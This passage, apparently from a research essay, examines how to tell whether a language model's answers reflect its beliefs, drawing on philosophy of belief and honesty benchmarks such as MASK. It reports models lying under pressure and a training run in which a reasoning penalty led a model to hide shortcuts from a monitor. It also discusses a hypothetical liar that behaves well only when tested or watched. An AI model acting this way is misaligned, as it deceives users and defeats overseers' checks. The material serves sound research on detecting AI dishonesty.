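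Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, so a judge reading the reasoning for signs of dishonesty would have seen an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

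This pressure may affect activations too. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace even when nobody interrupted it, and its behaviour improved. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement, so in this case the workspace and the behaviour had changed together. But if training what a model says can change its workspace, a penalty on its written reasoning might also change what the lens picks up, whether or not the model stops taking shortcuts.

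## Belief as a disposition, and where that account fails

If probes and decoders find nothing inside a model that corresponds to the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model may lack that belief. It may also have the belief without any corresponding internal item, because believing something may just be a matter of how one acts and reacts. On this dispositional account, a model with tangled weights could still have definite beliefs, and an observer could discover them from its behavior without looking at the weights. But the answer we want to check is part of that behavior, so we would be checking it partly against itself.

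### Beliefs and desires defined together

In 1984, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a compact version of the account, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI Wellbeing* as an influential statement of it. According to Stalnaker, people believe that p if they tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if p and their other beliefs were true. They desire that p if they tend to act in ways that would bring p about if their beliefs were true.

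Suppose a tourist who wants to see Australia's parliament buys a ticket to Sydney. The trip would satisfy that desire if Sydney were the capital, so buying the ticket fits the belief that it is. The belief is false because the plan depends on Sydney being the capital, and it isn't. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object that it is unclear how a disposition could be true or false. The fragility of a glass, for example, is neither. Stalnaker's account partly answers this objection because his dispositions have a condition for success that can fail to hold.

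Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that belief and desire are defined in terms of each other, so a system can't have one without the other. Neither definition mentions internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on a theory like Stalnaker's, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals.

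### Beer in the fridge

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) treats belief as a matter of dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. If Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, he has behavioural dispositions to say so when asked and to go to the fridge when he wants a beer. He also has a cognitive disposition to conclude that there is beer in the house. Finally, he has a phenomenal disposition, which is a tendency to have a certain conscious experience. In this case, he will feel surprised if he opens the fridge and finds no beer.

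Nobody could finish this list, but people largely agree about what belongs on it. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster of dispositions the stereotype for the belief. In his account, having the belief is just matching the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Personality traits arguably work the same way, since being hot-tempered is just a tendency to flare up at small provocations, cool down slowly, and so on.

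Some people match only part of the stereotype for a belief. Ellen sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. Geraldine sincerely tells a friend at lunch that her teenage son does not smoke marijuana, but when he comes home at two in the morning with bloodshot eyes, she accuses him of smoking it and rejects his denials. Schwitzgebel holds that Ellen and Geraldine are in between believing and not believing. This is different from being 60% confident, because Geraldine is quite sure at lunch that her son doesn't smoke and quite sure that night that he does. On his account, once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

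Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, says such cases are Schwitzgebel's main argument for the account. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that stored beliefs can explain them just as well, if people keep their beliefs in separate fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, Geraldine may likewise have contradictory beliefs in two different fragments, and her situation determines which one she draws on.

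The two explanations have different consequences for a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in response to one prompt and Sydney in response to another. If the model is in between believing and not believing each claim, it has no settled belief for either answer to contradict. If it has stored both claims, each answer could be a sincere report of a different fragment of its beliefs.

### Why the internals need not matter

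In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends the general idea that beliefs depend only on facts near the surface. These include behaviour and conscious experience, but not brain states or the low-level organisation of the mind.

One argument for the dispositional account appeals to intuition. Imagine an alien whose internal workings differ from ours as much as possible, but who recoils from plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Now imagine someone built exactly as we are who has none of these tendencies. We would say this person does not find them hideous, whatever their brain is like.

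Another argument appeals to why we care about beliefs. Suppose your friends Trina and Jordan both treat a pair of dungarees as hideous, but Trina has the usual human internals and Jordan has very different ones. A strict theorist might say that only Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, and use a different word for Jordan's state. You would still want a word for what they share, because knowing about it helps you choose a present for either of them. Schwitzgebel suggests that this shared state is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

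Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also argues that theories of stored representations commit their proponents to claims they cannot justify. A person might store "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "Australia's capital is Canberra", "the capital isn't Sydney", or all three, and a representationalist seems to have to say which are stored and which produced a given remark. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that these are ordinary empirical questions. People should usually be quicker to confirm a claim they have stored than one they must infer, so reaction times can help determine which claims are stored.

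Schwitzgebel's position is partly a prediction about how cognitive science will turn out. His blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) describes the discovery that would overturn it: an architectural structure that we could identify as what a person has when they believe that their daughter is at school. For language models, the equivalent would be a reliable way to read individual beliefs from the weights.

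Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" for machines, which drops the requirement of conscious experience. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it usually says so when asked, relies on it when it is relevant to other questions, rarely denies it or claims ignorance, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and continues to do all this unless it gets new evidence. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that the models of the time met this standard for Paris, but not for which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Experiments can measure how stable a model's answers are, but whether a perfectly stable pattern would be enough to check an answer against is a philosophical question.

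### The answer as part of the belief

The crudest form of the account makes the check useless. If believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia just means being disposed to answer "Sydney", then a model that reliably gives this answer believes it, and no reliable answer could be a lie. The check would compare the answer with itself, as it did in Network A.

Counting only sincere answers would be a circular way to find out what someone believes. Schwitzgebel includes a similar condition among those that people take for granted when they attribute dispositions. Joe will agree that there is beer in his fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, is able to respond, and "has not decided to lie about or evade the matter". But lying means saying what one believes to be false, so we have to know what Joe believes before we can tell whether he is lying.

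Schwitzgebel accepts that the account is circular but denies that this is a problem. A circular account can't replace all talk of belief with talk of something else, as many earlier dispositionalists hoped to do. Schwitzgebel only wants to describe when we can properly say that a particular person has a particular belief, and that description can mention the person's other beliefs and intentions. Most useful generalisations also rely on unstated conditions. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows down at around five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a holiday or a freak snowstorm has closed the roads. This generalisation is useful even though nobody can list all its exceptions.

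This defends the theory well, but it doesn't help a user who has just read the word "Sydney" and wants to know whether the condition about lying holds. We need the rest of the stereotype to check that. Joe may be stingy and tell a thirsty guest that he has no beer, but he still goes to the fridge for a beer once the guest has left. His denial conflicts with his other dispositions, so an answer can contradict a belief even if both consist of behaviour, as long as we don't count the answer when we work out the belief.

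Schwitzgebel considers a rule for distinguishing lies and other excusable exceptions from a real lack of belief. When people conceal something, misunderstand a question or give in to a threat, their unusual behaviour tends to stay within a narrow range of circumstances. If the gunman walked away, or the guest began speaking English, Joe would behave like a believer again. When someone denies having beer because he does not realise it is there, he also departs from the stereotype in many other ways. Schwitzgebel doubts that this rule adds much to our ordinary sense of when an exception matters. It is more useful for checking a model, because a checker can look for an answer that is out of line with nearly everything else the model does.

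A sincere answer can also conflict with the speaker's other behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act as if they thought otherwise. He argues that their judgement when they speak diverges from their lasting dispositions, so they are in between believing and not believing what they say. A test that treats every mismatch between answers and behaviour as a lie would wrongly class these people as liars. A mismatch between a model's answer and the rest of its behaviour could have the same innocent explanation.

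### A liar who never slips

Looking for inconsistent answers exposes a lying model only if it lies carelessly. Suppose two models both say Sydney is the capital of Australia. One has learned this falsehood and reports it sincerely. The other encodes that the capital is Canberra but acts as if it were Sydney in every test we run, so its results match the first model's. For example, it plans trips to parliament via Sydney Airport, infers that most foreign embassies are in Sydney, and expresses surprise at a map that shows otherwise.

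If the liar would drop the pretence in some situation that we have not tried, the two models still differ in their dispositions. The dispositional account then correctly implies that they have different beliefs, and we only lack the evidence to tell them apart. Joe's case is similar. If speaking would set off a bomb, he will not mention the beer, but he would mention it if there were no bomb.

More tests help only up to a point. Suppose the liar gives itself away in a fraction $q$ of situations, and we test $n$ situations at random. The probability that we miss it every time is

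$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, 1,000 tests miss the liar 37% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to bring that down to 5%. The calculation assumes that the liar cannot tell a test from ordinary use. If it can, it may never slip during a test, however many are run.

One way to test a model's answers is to observe how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. But this requires knowing whether the model does believe that, and a careful liar would have reason to conceal it. The evidence could still be valuable, but it relies on an assumption about what the model believes, which is the kind of assumption the test was meant to check.

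Now suppose that the pretence has no limits, so that no situation would make the model act on Canberra. Philosophers have long discussed similar cases. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but hardly ever show it, and Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block counts such examples among the decisive arguments against defining belief by behaviour alone.

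Schwitzgebel's wider account can deal with the perfect liar. A person who never admits that Canberra is the capital may still think it silently and feel uneasy at each lie. The stereotype for a belief includes such phenomenal and cognitive dispositions, so the liar does not match the stereotype for believing that Sydney is the capital. This reply is of little use for a language model, because nobody knows whether it has experiences. Belief* excludes experiences by design, and what remains of the cognitive dispositions ultimately reduces to behaviour. A model that kept up the pretence in every possible situation would therefore have the belief* that Sydney is the capital, and its answer would count as sincere.

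The purely behavioural version implies that a model does not believe Canberra is Australia's capital if nothing could ever lead it to rely on that fact. This may be right, since it is unclear in what sense such a model would believe it. But anyone who thinks the model would still be lying, because of something in its weights, must reject this version as a theory of belief. A model that hides a belief during tests but would act on it in other circumstances is compatible with the theory, though it can still defeat a check based on a limited set of tests.

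### One answer, many motives

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised a different difficulty in 1957. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in 25 minutes. He will set off to meet her only if he wants to pick her up and is not badly confused about the way. If he dislikes her, he may go in the opposite direction because of the same belief. No behaviour follows from a belief without a desire, so the same behaviour can fit many different beliefs.

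A small model makes the problem exact. Let $p$ be the probability that a language model assigns to Canberra's being the capital of Australia, and suppose it considers Sydney the only alternative. Let $d$ be the value it places on the user ending up with the right answer, so that a wrong answer has the value $-d$. If the user believes whatever the model says, the expected value of answering "Canberra" is

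$$V = p\,d - (1-p)\,d = (2p-1)\,d$$

and the value of answering "Sydney" is $-V$. The model gives whichever answer has the higher value.

| $p$ | $d$ | Value of "Canberra" | Value of "Sydney" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Canberra |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Canberra |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Sydney |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Sydney |

The last two rows are the lie and the honest error. The model gives the same answer in both and prefers it equally strongly, because reversing both the belief and the desire leaves $(2p-1)\,d$ unchanged.

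A bet seems to distinguish the liar from the mistaken model. Suppose the model also gains something worth $b$ if the city it names is correct and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The value of naming Canberra becomes $(2p-1)(d+b)$. With $b=3$, this value rises from −0.8 to 1.6 for the liar, which now names Canberra. It falls from −0.8 to −3.2 for the mistaken model, which still names Sydney.

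The bet distinguished the two models only because we assumed that both wanted to win. If the model that believes the capital is Sydney would prefer to lose, its $b$ is −3, its value for "Canberra" is also 1.6, and it again behaves exactly like the liar. However many bets we offer, we can explain a model's choices equally well by swapping Canberra and Sydney in its beliefs and adjusting its desires to match.

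With people, we dismiss the swapped explanation because hardly anyone wants to lose a bet. That assumption is reasonable because people have a great deal in common, but we can't infer it from the behaviour alone. We have less to go on with a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that prompts, pretraining, later training and developers' instructions all shape what a model does, with no clear order of priority among them. They also consider the possibility that a model's changing answers come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If so, the changing answers, which others take as evidence that the model has no belief on the matter, would be evidence that it is lying.

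Even the description of a behaviour may depend on the motive behind it. Block observes that the same movements could be throwing, or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. Similarly, the output "Sydney" is an assertion if the model is answering a question, but part of a story if the user has asked for fiction. An observer who records that the model asserted a falsehood has already assumed something about what the model was trying to do.

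Chisholm's argument defeats any theory that tries to define each belief by behaviour alone. Stalnaker's theory avoids this problem by defining beliefs and desires together. But if two complete sets of beliefs and desires fit all of a model's dispositions equally well, Stalnaker's definitions give no reason to prefer either. This might be tolerable for a disagreement about Geronimo's route to the station, but it is much harder to accept when the model is lying according to one set and honest according to the other. For people, Schwitzgebel's version can decide between the sets by appealing to what they experience, such as disappointment at losing the bet. For models, a check based on choices has to get its assumptions about desire from another source.

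### Clouseau's idle belief

In a neural network, the belief that dogs have fur might be a lasting disposition to produce a certain activation pattern when given the sentence "Dogs have fur." The network can have this disposition while it processes something else, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues rejected this proposal because propositional modularity requires that one belief can contribute to an inference while another belief the system holds does not.

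They reply by returning to Inspector Clouseau, whose conclusion that the butler is lying could rest on his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both. He may also have reached it earlier and now be repeating it. If a network does his thinking, it produces one pattern when given the claim about the butler, and it is disposed to produce a second for the claim about the train and a third for the claim about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues see no way to make sense of the idea that the disposition for the train contributed to the network's response to the claim about the butler while the one for the hotel did not, because the same weights underlie all of these dispositions.

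This matters for classifying false answers. When a model that has encoded Canberra as Australia's capital answers "Sydney", it may be lying, or it may have failed to recall the fact. In a lie, the belief about Canberra helps produce the answer, because the liar has to know which city to avoid, whereas in a lapse the belief is idle and plays no part. If no fact determines whether a disposition is active or idle, then lies can't be distinguished from lapses on that basis.

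Schwitzgebel responds that beliefs need not be separate causes. When we say that Clouseau accused the butler because he believed the train was not running, "because" need not introduce a separate cause. We also say that a glass broke because it was fragile, or that the slope of a curve increases because its equation is exponential. Explaining an action by a belief may be like explaining a breakage by fragility, which places the event in a wider pattern and helps us predict what else will happen.

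Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this gives up too much. They allow that dispositions can explain things. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps us understand why they have no credit card debt. But fragility alone never breaks a glass; something has to hit it. If the structure underlying a disposition is what causes the effect, then in a mind that structure is presumably a mental representation, and the dispositional account becomes the rival view that beliefs are representations. They add that inference is a causal process, in which believing one thing leads a person to believe another. Schwitzgebel includes the tendency to draw conclusions in the stereotype for a belief, so it is awkward to deny that beliefs help produce those conclusions.

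A dispositionalist could try to account for the difference in Clouseau's case with further dispositions. If he relied on the train, learning that it was running after all should make him at least hesitate, even if he then remembers the hotel, whereas if he relied on the hotel, the news should make no difference to him. Much of what we mean by relying on a belief may consist in differences like these. But they are facts about what Clouseau would do next, and we ordinarily treat them as signs of what happened when he drew the conclusion. Those signs would be misleading if he misremembered his reasons, as people sometimes do.

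This objection is serious for the dispositional theory. The dispositionalist must either give up the ordinary idea that there is a fact about which belief Clouseau used, or say more about causes than dispositions alone provide. The objection is less serious for checking a model's answers against its beliefs. To establish that an answer conflicts with a belief, we need to know what the belief is, but not how the answer came about. Calling the answer a lie is a further step, and only that step requires distinguishing a belief that was active in producing the answer from one that was not.

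### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation without any thinking. Its programmers first list every exchange that two people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions all make sense. The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. The machine then works as follows:

1. The user types a sentence, A.
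2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The user types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block suggests that the programmers could base the replies on one personality, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine would then respond sensibly to anything, although in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Nobody could build it. On a rough estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and 100 sentences per conversation, the list would have

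$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block needs only the bare possibility, because the target is a claim about what intelligence is.

The example was aimed at intelligence, but it also applies to belief. If Aunt Bertha believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the machine will say so, plan journeys accordingly and correct anyone who disagrees. It satisfies Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, at least for an hour. But nothing in the machine represents this fact in a form it could apply to a new question. Each reply that depends on the fact is a separate entry that a programmer wrote in advance.

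The machine can also appear to lie without having any belief that its answer contradicts. Suppose the programmers list the replies of a deceitful aunt, who says "Sydney" to strangers and "Canberra" to friends. An observer would find the same mismatch that exposes a liar, but the deceit would be entirely the programmers'. Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and wins admiration for brilliant games by copying each one's moves against the other, when the brilliance is the grandmasters'.

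Some dispositionalists would accept that the machine has beliefs. On purely behavioural views, Schwitzgebel notes, even an object made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always behaved like someone who did. On his own view, a machine without experiences could be at best an in-between case of believing. This reply is coherent, but it faults the machine for lacking consciousness, when the problem seems to be that the machine never works anything out. Block allows that Martians who behaved as we do but processed information quite differently would still be intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour, such as looking up every response, do not count as intelligence.

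Real systems raise a less extravagant version of the problem, because any finite set of answers fits more than one rule. A language model might name the capital it has encoded, or it might name the city that the user probably expects. For most users, these two rules produce the same answer for nearly every country, but they produce different answers for Australia if the model has encoded Canberra and the user expects Sydney. A model that follows the second rule may give hundreds of correct answers without any of them expressing its own view, and a researcher who has only those answers could mistake it for an honest model.

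Even when people's results agree completely, they may represent the task differently. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss an experiment in which people sorted playing cards under one of two instructions that describe the same pile. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. They explain the difference by how people represent the task, since the negative version requires an extra step for each card. A dispositionalist can add speed and errors to the list of dispositions, but that records the difference without explaining it.

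The best reply is to widen the list again to include how a system would respond to changes in its internal states. Block distinguishes a disposition, which has the form "given input $i$, the output is $o$", from a capacity, which has the form "given internal state $s$ and input $i$, the output is $o$". Block has in mind states such as having suitable motives or being free of paralysis, and the lookup machine also passes under that definition. But we could let $s$ cover any internal change. The test for tacit knowledge then applies. Altering one entry in the lookup machine would change a single reply, whereas altering a model's mechanism for recalling Australia's capital should change many answers, plans and inferences. Changing how a model represents its user should change its answer if it names the city the user expects, but not if it reports what it has encoded.

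On this wider definition, the lookup machine no longer has the same dispositions as Aunt Bertha, so it is no longer a counterexample. The careful liar also becomes easier to catch, because an intervention might disable the pretence and leave the knowledge in place. But the definition departs from Schwitzgebel's account, which explicitly excludes low-level architecture from the facts that settle what someone believes. A researcher who has to alter a model's activations to learn its dispositions is studying that architecture. Belief can still be called a disposition, but the check will again require access to the model's internals.

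## Estimating a belief from many answers

Most people who want to check a commercial model can't see its weights or alter its activations, so they can only ask it questions and compare the answers. If a model tells a customer that Sydney is the capital of Australia but names Canberra whenever nothing is at stake, the Canberra answers can serve as a readout of its belief. Any one of those answers could be a mistake, so researchers collect several.

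### Asking neutrally, then applying pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this idea into a test with 1,500 examples. They published 1,000 and held back 500 to check whether models do better on examples that developers could see. The test compares a model's statement under pressure with the same model's neutral answers, whereas Huan and colleagues measured lying by comparing answers with the facts. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it has no incentive to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer.

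Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page from the company that helped to build the benchmark, gives an example of a neutral question: "Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?" Suppose that in the matching pressure prompt (an invented one), the model is a sales assistant for a tour company whose brochure promises a living mammoth, and a parent asks whether the children will see it. The procedure is then:

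1. Give the model the pressure prompt once and record its reply.
2. Ask the neutral question three separate times. If the answers vary, the model has no belief on the matter.
3. If they agree, ask two related questions once each, such as "Are woolly mammoths extinct?" If either answer conflicts with the first three, the model has no belief.
4. Have another language model, the judge, record whether each reply implies that the zoo has living mammoths, implies that it doesn't, or commits to neither.
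5. Compare the reply under pressure with the belief.

| Three neutral answers | Related answers | Reply to the parent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no, no | Consistent | The zoo has a living mammoth | Lie |
| No, no, no | Consistent | The zoo has no living mammoths | Honest |
| No, no, no | Consistent | Families love this tour | Evasive |
| No, yes, no | Not needed | The zoo has a living mammoth | No belief |
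| Yes, yes, yes | Consistent | The zoo has a living mammoth | Honest but inaccurate |

The last row is an honest error.

The researchers skip part of this procedure for some examples. When the answer is a number, they don't ask the related questions. In 27% of the private examples, the prompt supplies the relevant facts and then encourages the model to misreport them, so there are no neutral questions. Those examples test whether a model contradicts something it has just read rather than something in its weights.

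### How often models contradict themselves

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The lying rates they list range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of the listed models was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many other replies were evasive or concerned matters on which the model had no consistent belief.

The researchers checked the automated verdicts against 150 examples they had labelled by hand, and the two matched in 86.4% of cases. They also followed up GPT-4o's replies by asking whether its last statement had been true, a question meant to take it out of its role. Excluding evasive replies, its answers matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time.

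Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which makes it more reasonable to attribute beliefs to them. But it also makes the honesty result harder to interpret, because the score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lies, and a model can't lie where it has no belief. A model that contradicts half of its beliefs scores 70% if it has clear beliefs on 60% of the examples, but 55% if it has them on 90%.

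Other versions of the score gave slightly weaker but still negative correlations. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers therefore say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a similar experiment, which also found that neither size nor stronger reasoning guarantees honesty.

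Many newer models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but about 45% for Code World Model itself. That report counts only honest replies, whereas Scale Labs' public ranking also credits evasive ones, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

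Part of the improvement may come from the pressure prompts, which people developed against seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later models may not have the same weaknesses. Tuning to the published examples probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because scores also rose on the private examples. On those, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with extended reasoning, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 95.3%.

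The trend has not been steady. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false, if it judges them fairly harmless.

These scores have had a role in release decisions. xAI set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK, then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%, as the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. But a good score doesn't show that a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as a secret impostor and found no significant relationship, though 12 models are too few to rule one out.

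### Whether the model is asserting anything

MASK uses situations in which a false reply could plausibly mislead somebody, but it does not test separately for an intention to deceive. In most categories, 15 to 25% of the prompts explicitly ask for the false position, as do about half of the prompts that request disinformation. A model that complies has contradicted its neutral answer, but the motive came from the prompt.

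About a fifth of the private examples ask the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, and it is debatable whether continuing a draft amounts to asserting what it says. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a language model, Jev, that judges whether other models' replies are deceptive. Jev raised 13 false alarms on these examples, and in 11 of them the benchmark's judge had found no commitment either way. In one, the model being judged had extended a draft that credited George Washington Carver with inventing peanut butter.

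Models do seem to distinguish asserting a sentence from merely saying it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves can be true, but asserting them together is absurd because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Like people, the models mostly judged such sentences worse than ordinary ones but better than contradictions. When the speaker was only reading the first half from a worksheet, the models' acceptance of the sentences rose by 40 percentage points, or 53 with reasoning switched on.

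This shows that the models know how assertion relates to belief, but not that their own assertions express their beliefs. The test was about a fictional speaker called Robin, and the models' written reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule about the paradox, which some of them often named. A competent liar needs to know the same rule, because a lie works only if the listener takes the assertion as a sign of belief.

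### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

MASK sorts a model's views into yes, no and no belief, or extracts a single figure. Smolin and Wilder instead estimate how strongly a model believes something. They ask 16 questions about the same case and look for one number $z$ between 0 and 1 that would explain all the answers.

Their 500 cases in each of three domains concern whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each case, the model states a probability, gives two ratings and makes 13 yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions come with a rule, which may be a probability threshold, a bet, or the costs of two kinds of mistake. A bet that wins $r$ points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when

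$$p\,r - (1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

A bet at four to one is equivalent to an instruction to act if the probability is above 20%, so someone with a coherent belief should make the same choice in both cases.

In the statistical model, each case has a hidden belief $z$, and each answer $a_j$ depends on $z$ and the question:

$$z \sim P, \qquad a_j \mid z \sim F_j(z)$$

$P$ is the distribution of beliefs across cases, and $F_j$ describes how a belief becomes an answer to question $j$. The answers are independent once $z$ is fixed, so $z$ has to account for everything they have in common. For yes-or-no decisions,

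$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Requiring $\beta_j$ to be positive means that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The stated probability is a noisy report whose average is $z$.

One version of the model replaces the right-hand side with $\alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau_j)]$, where $\tau_j$ is the threshold that the instructions imply. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 3$, two models with different beliefs about a patient would act as follows:

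| Threshold for acting | Chance of acting if $z = 0.3$ | Chance of acting if $z = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 83% | 4% |
| 10% | 98% | 32% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 82% |

A model with a belief of 0.3 is about 47 times as likely as one with a belief of 0.08 to act at the three lower thresholds and decline to act at the highest. An observer can therefore estimate a model's belief from its choices, without asking it for a probability.

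The test is whether a belief inferred from some of the answers predicts the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95% of pairs of outcomes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation. They also stayed accurate when the researchers had fitted the formula to other domains and other kinds of rule. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, whose choices depended more on the wording. These models often chose to act only at a higher probability when the action was described as a bet. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

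Wilder argues in a blog post that being predictable is not enough for having beliefs, and that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. The formula therefore allows only simple relationships between belief and action. A model could have failed this test, and the weaker models partly did, so the stronger models' success is evidence of coherence.

The beliefs in question, though, are mostly views a model forms when it reads about a patient, which are closer to judgements made on the spot than to a standing belief about Canberra. In a further experiment, two models wrote several separate passages of reasoning about each case, and the researchers asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which passage came before. The same weights can therefore lead to noticeably different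 judgements of the same evidence.

### Turning answers into a degree of confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) question whether any standard method measures how confident a model is. They also think it is unsettled whether models have degrees of belief at all.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that software samples the reply's tokens at random, weighted by probability, so a model that reports 75% might have reported 60% if sampled again. We therefore can't equate a single report with the belief.

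Another method is to ask many times and count the answers. The result then depends on settings that have nothing to do with the model's beliefs. One of them is temperature, $T$, which divides the score $x_k$ of each token before the scores become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose a model answers only "Canberra" or "Sydney", and gives "Canberra" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1. It will give "Canberra" 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens. That removes the distortion, but they still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match the strength of a belief, though they leave open that someone may find one.

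Temperature also matters for MASK's consistency check. At a temperature close to zero, a model asked the same question three times will nearly always give the same answer, so agreement between the repeats would show very little. Only the related questions would then meaningfully test consistency.

A third method reads the probabilities of the tokens directly, which avoids the randomness of sampling. But these are probabilities of words, and a belief concerns a proposition. Suppose that, when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, other words of agreement 0.10, words of denial 0.10, "Possibly" 0.15 and irrelevant words 0.05. Counting only "Yes" would put its confidence at 0.60, and counting all words of agreement would put it at 0.70. Dividing agreement by the total of agreement and denial would give 0.875. Keeling and Street reject all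 three formulas. The last seems the most reasonable, but it discards words like "Possibly", which express a legitimate attitude to the claim.

Smolin and Wilder's results are a partial answer to the objection to stated confidence. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. A single report can therefore be a good measurement even though chance affects it. But it predicts more of the model's answers and decisions, so this success doesn't show that the report matches anything apart from them.

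### Questions about the past

Asking a model what it believed earlier has a further problem, because the question adds text to the conversation and so changes the model's activations. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a game in which a user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model says 7, but it may not have chosen 7 before it was asked.

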